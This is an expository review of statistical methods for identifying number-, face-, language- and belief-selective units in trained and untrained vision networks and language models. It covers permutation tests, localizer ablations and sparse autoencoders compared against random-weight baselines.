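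A simple way to compare one trained network with many untrained ones is to rank them. Suppose a researcher tests K untrained networks, and r of them have at least as large a share of selective units as the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is therefore

p = (1 + r) / (K + 1)

If 4 of 100 untrained networks match or exceed the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value 100 networks can give. With 5 untrained networks, the lowest possible value is 1/6, or about 0.17, so no difference, however large, could be significant. In a test of whether training lowers the share, r is the number of untrained networks whose share is at or below the trained network's. If the researcher did not choose a direction in advance, p is twice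 the smaller of the two one-sided values.

Nasr and Nieder tested 100 untrained networks, enough to judge whether the trained network's share of selective units was unusual, but they reported only the average share. The trained network's 10.47% would be clearly unusual if the 100 shares ranged from 14% to 20%, but not if they ranged from 5% to 30%. The images also changed with each network, so the range would include variation between image samples. Giving every network the same images removes that variation from the comparison, and repeating the test with a second set can then show whether the result holds beyond the first.

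The ranking also works for a whole curve, as long as each network receives a single score, such as its average share over all sample sizes. Running a separate test at each sample size and reporting the best result would raise the false-positive rate.

A low p-value from this test shows that one trained network differs from untrained ones. Another training run might give a different result, so a general claim about training needs several trained networks. Using several also adds statistical power. If five trained networks all have higher shares than five separately drawn untrained ones, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or 0.004, compared with 0.17 when one trained network has a higher share than five untrained ones. Studies often have only one trained network, probably because training each one takes many passes through more than a million photographs, whereas drawing random weights takes almost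 no computation.

Cho and colleagues compared each of 20 trained AlexNets with its own starting weights in a paired t-test. The test uses the difference within each pair, so variation between starting weights that affects both members of a pair equally cancels out. They had only one network each for most of the other architectures, so for those they could not estimate how much the effect of training varies from run to run.

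*Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) used the same approach earlier, with 144 networks that differed in architecture and starting weights. A classifier learned to judge which of two images had more dots. Its judgements followed the total perimeter of the dots more closely than their number in "young" networks, but followed number more closely in "mature" ones. For both differences, the signed-rank test statistic had an absolute value of 10.41, the maximum for 144 pairs, so each difference went the same way in every network.

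## Selective units in untrained networks

Selective units in an untrained network may mean that the test is flawed, as Zhang and Wu concluded, or that layers of random filters produce units tuned to numbers or faces. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wu's paper wondered whether even the tuning curves recorded from animals have much to do with number.

Both explanations can be true of the same unit. A random filter can respond reliably to a pattern that is common in images of six dots, or of faces, even though the pattern itself is neither the number six nor a face.

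### Number units without learning

Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, argued in 2021 that the selectivity is real. The university's summary, *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), reports that they found number-selective units in networks with random weights, and that the units' tuning followed the Weber-Fechner law. The units' responses were also enough to judge which of two images had more dots, even when total dot area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer. The team concluded that the units encode number itself. The experiment with shuffled AlexNet weights, from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, was a preliminary version of this work.

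Kim and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. The earlier layers of a random network contain units whose responses rise steadily with number and others whose responses fall. Each later unit adds up many of these responses with random weights, and some of the sums happen to peak at an intermediate number.

The table shows how this works with two hypothetical input units. Each of the last four rows represents a later unit that gives the same two inputs different weights.

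| | 2 dots | 4 dots | 6 dots | 8 dots | 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Falling input | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Rising + falling | 10 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 × rising + falling | 10 | 17 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Rising + 2 × falling | 20 | 22 | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| Rising − falling, rectified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

With equal weights, the sum peaks at six dots. Doubling the weight of the rising input moves the peak to eight, and doubling the weight of the falling input moves it to four. With one negative weight, the later unit's response rises with the number of dots.

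The peaks depend on the inputs being curved, because two straight lines add up to another straight line, which can only peak at an end. The rising input levels off while the falling input drops faster and faster, so their sum rises at small numbers and falls at large ones. Pooling is one likely source of the curvature, because it keeps only the largest response in each block, and an extra dot makes less difference once most blocks already contain one.

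The mechanism also predicts which numbers the units will prefer. If the two weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, a quarter of the later units have two negative weights and never respond. Of the others, about 77% peak at two or ten dots and the rest at a number in between. Real units have many more inputs, so the proportions will differ, but the prediction fits the skew towards both ends of the range in the untrained network of Nasr and Nieder.

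*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* gives separate evidence that random networks contain such inputs. It used a regression to find units whose responses depended strongly on number and only weakly on the dots' total area. One layer had 23 of these units before learning and 62 after the network learned from unlabeled images. Their responses all rose or fell with number, and learning mainly added units whose responses fell. The mechanism doesn't require random weights, and *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites it for networks trained on object recognition as well.

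### Tuned to number or to edges

This mechanism is not specific to number. If the rising and falling inputs follow the total edge length of the dots, the later unit will be tuned to a medium edge length, but its response will still peak when plotted against number.

However, such a unit would prefer different numbers in different stimulus sets. In the images of Nasr and colleagues, 12 dots in the standard set have a total edge length of about 530 pixels. In the area-and-density set, where the dots shrink as their number grows, it takes about 18 dots to reach that length. A unit tuned to 530 pixels would therefore prefer 12 dots in the first set and about 18 in the second. This shift would appear in the ANOVA as an interaction, which is easy to miss with a small sample.

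This may be why the share of selective units in Zhang and Wu's untrained network fell as they added images. The number-selective units that Kim and colleagues reported should also be counted at several sample sizes on the same images. Comparing each unit's preferred number between stimulus sets, on held-out images, would be more informative, because the preferred number of a unit tuned to edges should shift by a predictable amount.

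Edge length could also explain success at judging which image has more dots. If the dots in each image are circles of equal size, their total edge length is proportional to the square root of the product of their number and total area. Suppose twelve dots in one image cover 20% less area than eight dots in another. A classifier that relied on area would choose the wrong image, but one that relied on edge length would answer correctly, because the twelve dots still have about 10% more edge. The edge-based classifier would fail only if the twelve dots covered less than two thirds of the area of the eight. Trials of that kind would show whether the judgements depend on number or edge length.

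### Face units in a hundred random networks

The same laboratory then looked for face units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and recorded the 43,264 units of its last convolutional layer (256 feature maps of 13 by 13 positions). To select units, they used 200 greyscale images from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position.

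A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other classes, with p < 0.001 in a rank-sum test. This test compares the ranks of the responses, so they don't need to be normally distributed. The researchers did not correct for the number of units tested. Over 100 random networks, an average of 250 units (0.58% of the layer) passed, with a standard deviation of 63.

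Chance cannot explain this count. If the units' responses were unrelated to the class of the image, a single comparison at this threshold would produce about 43 false positives in the layer, and only about 22 of these would favour faces. A face unit must respond significantly more strongly to faces in every comparison. Even though the comparisons are not independent, because they share the same face images, chance would produce far less than one face unit per network.

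The share of units that passed also depended on the layer. It was 0.008% in the first convolutional layer, 0.047% in the second and 0.49% in the third. One would expect this increase if the units respond to large patterns, because a unit in the first layer receives a patch of the image too small to contain much of a face.

Baek and colleagues also varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, and the number of selective units hardly changed. This adds less than it might seem because, biases aside, the scale of the weights doesn't affect the result of either a rank-sum test or the ANOVA.

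### More images find more face units

As the sample grows, the face test becomes easier to pass and the three-part rule for number becomes harder. The face test requires only significant differences in favour of faces, whereas the number rule also requires that some effects not be significant.

The table shows the approximate chance that a unit passes if its average response to faces is higher than its average response to each of five other classes by the same amount. The calculation assumes normally distributed responses.

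| Difference in favour of faces | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | 800 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 standard deviations | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.3 standard deviations | under 0.1% | 8% | 98% |
| 0.6 standard deviations | 8% | 98% | over 99% |

A unit with random weights almost always has a higher average response to one of the six classes than to the others, because an exact tie is very unlikely. With enough images, the test would therefore label almost every active unit selective for something. The 250 face units are the ones whose preference was strong enough to detect with 200 images per class, and the test would find more with a larger sample. Almost any face unit would still count as selective in a larger sample, which is a much harder requirement for a number unit to meet.

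The strength of the preference is a better guide. With 200 images per class, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between a unit's mean responses to the two classes is enough for significance. Someone using only that unit's response to tell faces from flowers would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Baek and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for faces with a face-selectivity index, the average response to faces minus the average response to everything else, divided by a pooled standard deviation. They called the average index of their units comparable to that of 158 monkey neurons because a rank-sum test detected no significant difference (p = 0.077). A nonsignificant result does not establish similarity, and a second test in the same paper, which compares whole distributions, detected a difference (p = 0.0002).

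### What the face units respond to

The researchers tested whether the units were responding to parts of faces, such as an eye, or to local texture. They used scrambled faces, in which small patches are in the wrong places, and texforms, which preserve the texture of a face but not its overall arrangement. The units responded more to a randomly chosen intact face than to a randomly chosen scrambled face about 88% of the time, and more than to a randomly chosen texform about 83% of the time. Neither kind of altered face drew a higher response than ordinary objects.

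The texforms are the more convincing control because scrambled faces were among the classes used to select the units. The selected units were therefore bound to respond less to scrambled faces.

Selection cannot explain the responses to new faces. Baek and colleagues showed the units four sets of faces that had played no part in selecting them:

- 50 remaining faces from their own collection
- 16 faces from earlier experiments on monkeys
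- 50 photographs from a public database, in colour and in grey
- 50 faces generated by a computer program, also in colour and in grey

In every case, a randomly chosen new face drew a stronger response than a randomly chosen non-face image at least 73% of the time. Upside-down faces drew a weaker response than upright ones, although turning an image upside down does not change its brightness, contrast or total edge length. The units must therefore respond to some arrangement of light and dark that upright faces share.

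To find the arrangement of light and dark that a unit prefers, the researchers showed the network 2,500 images of blurred light and dark spots in random positions. They added the images together, weighting each by the unit's response, and repeated this 100 times, starting each round from the previous result. The final pictures for face units looked roughly like a face, and matched the face images better than the pictures for other units did. The method helps show what a unit prefers, but it does not provide independent evidence of face selectivity. If a unit acts like a template compared with the image, and the researchers picked it because faces match it, its preferred picture will look something like a face.

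A second method produced pictures with a generative network trained on natural photographs. That training may partly explain why the pictures look natural.

A layer of random filters contains many thousands of rough templates, and some will resemble the blurred average of a class of images. This should happen more often for classes whose members look similar to each other and different from everything else. Baek and colleagues found evidence for this in the same study. They tested 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train most of these networks, and found selective units for only 39, including the gazania, a flower with petals around a dark centre. Among those 39 classes, the ones whose images clustered more tightly in the network's responses tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59).

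Units were also selective for classes other than faces. In the detailed analysis of the six original classes, 772 units were selective for horns, 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands.

*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a 2022 study from the same laboratory, found a similar pattern with nine kinds of furniture and household objects. In 20 random networks, an average of 565 units were selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors, while the other six classes, which included beds, desks and tables, averaged only 32. Toilet units still preferred toilets rotated by 45 degrees, but not those rotated by 90. The preference held over a wider range of angles than image similarity would predict.

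The study again explains this by random summation. Some units in the fourth layer respond to a toilet from one angle. If a unit in the fifth layer happens to give similar weights to several of these, it responds to the toilet from all of those angles. Summing units that prefer different angles can produce a flat curve, just as summing rising and falling units can produce a peak.

The label "viewpoint-invariant" has the same weakness as the set and interaction tests for number, because both studies applied it to units in which an ANOVA found no significant effect of viewpoint. The face study used ten faces at each of five angles. At the study's corrected threshold, the test would miss a real viewpoint effect about 92% of the time if the effect's variance were 6% of the error variance. The 2022 study used 50 images per angle and would miss such an effect about 10% of the time.

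Together, these results make it unlikely that the face units are errors of the test, because the units respond to an arrangement found in new faces and absent from texforms. But the units could be responding either to faces as such or to a coarse pattern of light and dark, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well. To distinguish between them, one could show the units objects that share the pattern, such as an electrical socket or the front of a car, and faces that lack it, such as faces in profile or lit from below.

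### Reading faces out of random responses

Baek and colleagues also asked whether the face units carry enough information to detect a face. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups, on the units' responses to 40 faces and 40 other images, then tested it on new images. It did better than chance with a single face unit, and it did about as well with 465 face units as with all 43,264 units in the layer.

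For comparison, the researchers used units that were not selective for any class. A single such unit performed no better than chance, and 465 of them performed clearly worse than 465 face units.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the non-selective units were not a typical sample of the layer. There were 7,776 of them, and adding the units selective for faces and the four kinds of object brings the total to about 9,200, which leaves some 34,000 units in neither group. If the researchers chose the non-selective units because their responses hardly differed between classes, those units would have been of little use to a classifier. A random sample of 465 units from the whole layer would show how much better the face units are than ordinary ones.

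Even with these images, the classifier could also detect faces from units selective for other objects. For example, a unit selective for horns responds less to a face than to a horn, so its response helps to tell the two apart.

A classifier can learn a good deal from random features, because each random filter keeps some information about the image and training can combine thousands of them to suit the task. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier recognized everyday objects about as well from a single layer of random filters as from a trained layer. Cho and colleagues' classifier used features from an untrained AlexNet to identify the exact number of dots far more often than chance.

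Reading a concept out of a trained layer shows that training put it there only if the same classifier does worse on the untrained layer. Reading it out of an untrained layer doesn't show that the layer has organised the images by that concept. A classifier trained directly on the pixels would be a useful second baseline. If it did as well as the classifier on the untrained layer, the random layers would not have made the concept easier to extract.

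### What training does to the units

If selective units exist before training, the network might still build on them as it learns. Baek and colleagues trained their networks on three collections of photographs: one with as few faces as possible, ordinary ImageNet, and ImageNet with an added class of faces. The table gives the average number of face units per network, assuming that each of the study's pooled totals comes from ten networks.

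| Network | Face units per network | Face-selectivity index compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 427 | |
| Trained with few faces | 245 | Lower |
| Trained on ImageNet | 356 | Lower |
| Trained on ImageNet and faces | 359 | Higher |

The untrained average is much higher than the 250 in the first experiment. The gap is larger than expected from variation between random networks, so some detail of the setup probably differed.

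Training reduced the number of face units in all three cases, but the face units became more selective when the network had to recognise faces. Compared with before training, a classifier using these units also detected faces better after training with the face class and worse after training with few faces. The researchers suggest that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weak ones. This is plausible, but confirming it would require following individual units through training.

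The comparison is also harder to interpret because the collection with few faces had 500 classes instead of 1,000, so it was missing other categories as well as faces. The added faces came from the study's own stimuli, and if the researchers did not set some of them aside, the network may have learned to recognise the same images used to measure its selectivity.

*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* tracked individual units in a network trained on number, looking for those that were number-sensitive before training and kept the same preferred number afterwards. When the researchers cut the connections from these units to the output layer, accuracy still reached 99.7%, but when they instead cut the connections from all the other units, it fell to 25%. The early number units were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the task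 the network had learned.

The second result is weaker because the output layer learned its weights with all the units present. It might have worked better with only the early units if the researchers had retrained it on them. Both results also depend on the size of the group. Removing a few units of any kind may do little harm, while keeping only a few may do a lot of harm, whichever units they are.

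### Whether a trained network needs selective units

Researchers disagree about how much selective units matter partly because they measure selectivity differently. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on the same large set of units in a trained AlexNet and got widely differing estimates. By some measures, a unit looked like a detector for one kind of object, but when the researchers counted hits and false alarms, even the most selective units missed many images of their object, responded to many images of other things, or both.

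Deleting a unit shows whether the trained network depends on it, but not whether the network could have learned the task without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, which is how much a unit's responses differ between classes of image. The network then had to learn its task with more or less selectivity than it would normally develop.

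Penalising selectivity made ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, more accurate by over 2%. In a smaller network trained on ten classes of tiny photographs, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network tested less accurate.

These networks evidently did not need units devoted to single classes to distinguish the classes. The result concerns classes a network is trained to recognize, so it doesn't settle whether a network needs units for number, which an object-recognition network isn't trained to output. But it removes the usual reason for assuming that a selective unit must be important.

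Silencing experiments could apply the untrained control to this question. The researcher trains a classifier on each network's responses, silences the selective units in both networks, and compares how much accuracy each classifier loses. The figures in this table are invented.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| All units active | 90% | 80% |
| Selective units silenced | 70% | 61% |
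| Equally many other units silenced | 86% | 77% |

In the trained network, silencing the selective units lowers the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and silencing other units lowers it by 4. The 16-point difference doesn't show that training gave the selective units a special role, because the difference is the same in the untrained network. The classifier relies on these units because they vary most with the concept, and it would do so however their selectivity arose.

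## The same tests in language models

Language models predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Researchers have searched them for units that respond to language, emotion, belief or number. They give the model texts in two or more conditions, record every unit's response, and then test each unit for a difference between conditions or rank the units by how strongly their responses differ.

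Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block uses information from earlier tokens to compute new values, which it adds to the numbers in the list. A unit is one position in the list after one block. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and lists of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units.

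A unit has a separate response to every token, so researchers first have to reduce each text to one response per unit, usually the response to the last token or an average over several tokens. As in an image network, all the variation within a condition comes from differences between the inputs.

### Belief units and paired stories

In an experiment with human patients, 49 of 212 recorded neurons (23%) responded differently to stories in which a character's belief was true and stories in which it was false. In an early study, *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) looked for units in language models that respond to other people's beliefs. They gave the models 76 similar stories in 38 pairs. In one pair, Mary either puts fish in a jewelry box while her son isn't looking or puts jewelry in it while he watches. Both stories end with the same question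 about what he expects to find.

The researchers averaged each unit's response over the tokens of the question and compared the two kinds of story with a rank-sum test at a threshold of 0.05. They described no correction for the number of units. For each model, they reported the layer with the largest share of significant units. This share averaged 3.9% in models with at least 12 billion weights and 0.6% in models with 7 billion or fewer. Falcon-40b had the highest share, at 6.3%.

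At a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of unresponsive units should pass if the 76 stories are unrelated, as the test assumes. By that standard, most of these results look no better than chance. But the two stories in a pair share a setting, many of their words and the whole question, so a unit's responses to them are probably similar. Much of the variation that the test counts as noise then comes from differences between pairs, which cancel out when the two conditions are compared. If the correlation within pairs were 0.5, an unresponsive unit would pass only about 0.6% of the time, and at 0.9 it would almost never pass.

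The 3.9% may therefore be well above chance. Repeated label shuffles could measure the chance rate here too, if each shuffle swapped "true" and "false" only within pairs and recorded the largest share in any layer.

As a control, Jamali and colleagues scrambled the words of each story. The share of significant units then fell significantly in the large models. They also trained a classifier on whole layers to tell true-belief from false-belief stories. In the large models, it was right about 75% of the time on pairs it had not seen. With scrambled stories, its accuracy averaged 55% across all models. The responses must therefore depend on word order.

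The units' responses need not depend on belief, however. False-belief stories often contain phrases such as "wasn't looking" or "is unaware", and scrambling breaks up these phrases along with the plot. A better control would keep the phrase but make the belief true. For example, if the son isn't looking while Mary puts jewelry in the jewelry box, he will still correctly expect to find jewelry there. The study also compared large models with small ones, but not trained models with untrained ones, so it can't show whether training produced the units.

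### Sentences from the same template

Paired stories make the test too strict, but it becomes too lenient when each condition has its own set of templates (sentences with blanks to fill in). Twenty sentences from one template differ in a name or an object but share their length, grammar and most of their words, so they are not twenty independent samples.

Suppose a researcher compares 100 angry sentences with 100 calm ones. Each condition uses five templates, with 20 sentences from each. The table shows roughly how often a unit that does not respond to anger would pass a t-test at a threshold of 0.01.

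| Share of variation due to template | Same templates in both conditions | Different templates in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 45% |

With different templates, the variance of a condition's average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of sentences per template and ρ is the share of variation due to template. With 20 sentences and a share of 10%, the factor is 2.9, so 100 sentences are worth only about 34 independent ones. In a model with 131,072 units, a false-positive rate of 13% would produce about 17,000 "anger units".

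Writing more sentences from the same templates makes this worse because it increases m. The simplest remedy is to average each unit's responses within a template and treat each template as one observation. This requires many more than five templates.

### Words in place of concepts

The same calculation applies to words. Six dots can appear almost anywhere in an image, but a sentence usually expresses anger with one of a few words, such as "furious". A unit that responds to that word will therefore seem to respond to anger.

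This can happen even in a model that has learned nothing. Suppose the embeddings are random, five words express anger and five express calm, and each word appears in 20 sentences. At a word's position, each unit in the embedding has the same random value in all 20 sentences. All the variation is then between words, and about 60% of the units would pass the t-test at 0.01, although nothing in the model distinguishes anger from calm.

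Testing the units on new words for the same concept would reveal most of these false positives. It would also help to test them on the original words used without the concept, as in "a furious pace".

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used a chi-squared test to select units for verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs in Llama-3. Disabling the selected units changed the part-of-speech label 46.3% of the time for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% for random units. But many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so units for many individual words could produce the same result. Testing words such as "plant", which can be a noun or a verb, would help to show whether the units respond to parts of speech or to individual words.

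### A concept-by-template ANOVA

A researcher might try to exclude units that respond to wording by adapting the three-part rule for number units, replacing number with concept and stimulus set with template.

For example, suppose two concepts, anger and calm, are tested with the same four templates. This gives eight cells, each containing n sentences with different names, objects and emotion words. Assume the variance of a unit's concept effect is 10% of the error variance, the variance of its template effect is 2% of the error variance, and there is no interaction. All three tests use a threshold of 0.01, and the sentences within a cell are independent.

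| Sentences per cell | Concept effect detected | Template effect detected | Unit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 2% | 24% |
| 10 | 57% | 5% | 54% |
| 25 | 97% | 16% | 81% |
| 50 | over 99% | 41% | 59% |
| 100 | over 99% | 81% | 18% |
| 200 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

As with number units, a unit's chance of passing rises with the sample size and then falls. A language model has to track wording to predict the next token, so probably few units have no template effect at all. An equivalence test with a stated limit avoids this problem for text, as it does for images.

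Passing the test shows only that a unit's response differs on these four templates. If the claim is about angry sentences in general, the templates are a small sample, so the researcher should divide the mean square for concept by the mean square for the interaction instead of by the mean square for error. With four templates, this ratio has 1 and 3 degrees of freedom and must exceed about 34 to be significant at 0.01. Adding sentences to each cell does not change that threshold, but using 40 templates lowers it to about 7.3.

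### Taking the top one per cent

Many recent studies rank units instead of counting those that pass a test. The method comes from brain imaging, where a localizer is a short experiment that finds the regions that respond more to one condition than another. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a standard language localizer to 18 language models. They measured each unit's response to the last token of 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and computed a t-value for the difference. They called the 1% of units with the highest t-values language-selective.

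The localizer selects a fixed percentage of units, which is about 1,311 in Llama-3-8B. It would return that many whatever the two conditions were, even if every response were random. With random responses, the selected units would have t-values above about 2.3, with an average of 2.7, and would appear selective on the texts used to select them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the localizer "finds language-selective units" in the 18 models, but selecting a fixed percentage always returns some units.

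AlKhamissi and colleagues had better evidence that the units respond to language. They showed the selected units new sentences and non-words, along with scrambled sentences, nonsense sentences with normal grammar, arithmetic and computer code. The units again responded most to ordinary sentences, while random units showed a different pattern. They also measured each layer's selectivity using p-values corrected for the false discovery rate, a measure that can be zero, unlike a fixed percentage of units.

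The accuracy of a ranking also depends on sample size. Suppose 1% of a model's units really respond more to one condition, by half a standard deviation, and the rest respond equally to both on average. With 240 independent texts per condition, about 98% of the units ranked in the top 1% would really be selective. With 10 texts per condition, only about 9% would be, and the rest would rank that high by chance.

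The standard localizer for beliefs has only 10 stories per condition. One set is about people with false beliefs, and the other is about outdated photographs, maps or signs. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that 10 stories are enough to find the corresponding regions in the brain. In a language model, however, researchers have to use the localizer to pick out single units from a hundred thousand or more.

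### Disabling the selected units

After selecting the units, researchers usually set the units' responses to zero and measure the model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in ten models with three collections of language tasks. Disabling the top 0.125% of language units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, while disabling the same number of random units lowered it by 0.1. With the top 1% disabled, models could no longer complete the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and produced strings of fragments instead.

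Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a different explanation. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing these values less precisely can ruin a model. If the localizer selected such units, setting them to zero would cause severe damage even if they had nothing to do with language.

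A unit with high values does not necessarily have a high t-value, because the t-test, like the ANOVA, ignores the scale of a unit's responses. The localizer could still select many of the outliers, while a random 1% of units would include only about 1% of them. A fairer control would use random units whose average values are similar to those of the selected units. Replacing each response with its average instead of zero would also help, and Hanna and colleagues consider this less harmful.

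Disabling the language units also does not separate language from other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its instructions, so it fails at any task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the brain's language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

The researchers found specialised units for beliefs and for demanding mental work in some models but not in others. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested these localizers in 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. They used the same 10 belief stories and 10 photograph stories, and compared hard with easy arithmetic to find units for mathematics. They then tested the models on six sets of questions after disabling the top 1% of units,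 the bottom 1%, or random units chosen 15 times per model.

Disabling the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did. On one set of mathematics questions, disabling the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than disabling the top ones. Disabling the units selected for mathematics also harmed performance on belief questions more than disabling the units selected for belief. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the localizer may not identify units that matter for these tasks, and recommend larger and more varied sets of texts.

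The bottom units may be a poor control. If the ranking used signed differences, as in the earlier study, the bottom units responded most strongly to the comparison texts, so they could be just as important as the top ones. Units with differences close to zero would be more neutral. However, a poor control would not explain the localizer's failure, because the top units did no better when compared with random units.

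Hanna and colleagues searched five models for the smallest set of connections that could perform a task while everything outside the set received activations from a different text. This method does not select units by their responses. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and five required reasoning or knowledge. Two language tasks typically had only 15% of their combined connections in common, compared with 11% for a language task and a reasoning task. If a model had a single language network, the five language tasks should have shared most of their connections. However, the sets found for language tasks performed other language tasks better than reasoning tasks, so the model may still treat the two kinds differently.

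### Why random transformers carry information

None of the localizer studies described here tests an untrained model in its main experiments. Researchers could give an untrained model the same sentences and non-words and count the units that respond differently to the two, but disabling those units would reveal nothing, because the model can't perform the language tasks anyway.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that their language units predicted activity in the brain's language regions better than random units did. But *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that every untrained model it tested predicted brain activity better than chance. Giving each word a fixed random list of numbers worked as well as an untrained LSTM (an older type of language model) and better than untrained transformers. So a model can predict brain activity to some extent just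 by always producing the same numbers for the same word.

A random transformer has this property too. Each token starts with a fixed embedding, and because every block adds its output to the list it received, part of the embedding remains after the last block. The embeddings are random, and two lists of 4,096 independent random numbers with an average of zero usually have a correlation within about 0.03 of zero, so a detector for one token will rarely respond to another.

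### Features learned from random weights

This matters for sparse autoencoders, which look for combinations of units instead of single ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's responses from a much larger set of values, called latents, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had units, with 32 active for each token. The researchers compared the trained models with three random versions and a control:

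- The models' own starting weights, before any training.
- New random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the model.
- The same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings left in place.
- A trained model in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so that a word no longer had consistent numbers.

To test whether a latent was interpretable, Heap and colleagues had a language model read texts in which the latent was active and write a description of it. The language model then saw new examples with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. They scored 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder this way. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained model, while those from the control scored near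 chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the responses of the random and trained models with similar accuracy.

The control explains much of this result. Its latents became impossible to describe once the link between a word and the numbers that represent it was lost, even though the blocks kept all their trained weights. The random models kept that link despite losing everything learned in training. A latent that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe and predict, so it can get an excellent score even in a model that has learned nothing.

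Heap and colleagues also show why a random layer need not destroy sparse structure. Suppose a token's list x combines a few active features z, each with its own direction in the matrix D, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few features are active, but their directions are now the columns of WD. An autoencoder can learn these directions just as it would have learned the old ones. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but the structure survived these in the researchers' small simulations. Random layers also made some inputs sparser, so they may add structure as well as preserve it. The researchers do not claim to know which effect matters more in a full transformer.

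Models with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model with its original starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the scale of the weights, which training can change a great deal.

### Measures that separated trained from random models

The trained and random models differed more clearly in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

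H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on one token, and the sum runs over all tokens. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens, such as "court", "judge" and six other legal words, has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents something abstract. The control's entropy was consistently high because its latents responded to tokens with no consistent pattern. A latent is more likely to represent something abstract if it responds to many tokens and has a description that predicts when it will be active.

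Interpretability scores can separate trained from random models in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores did so for single-layer transformers, and in their own study the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. They also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare, whereas many language concepts appear seldom and have their own words. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites their study, examines more broadly whether sparse autoencoders outperform random baselines.
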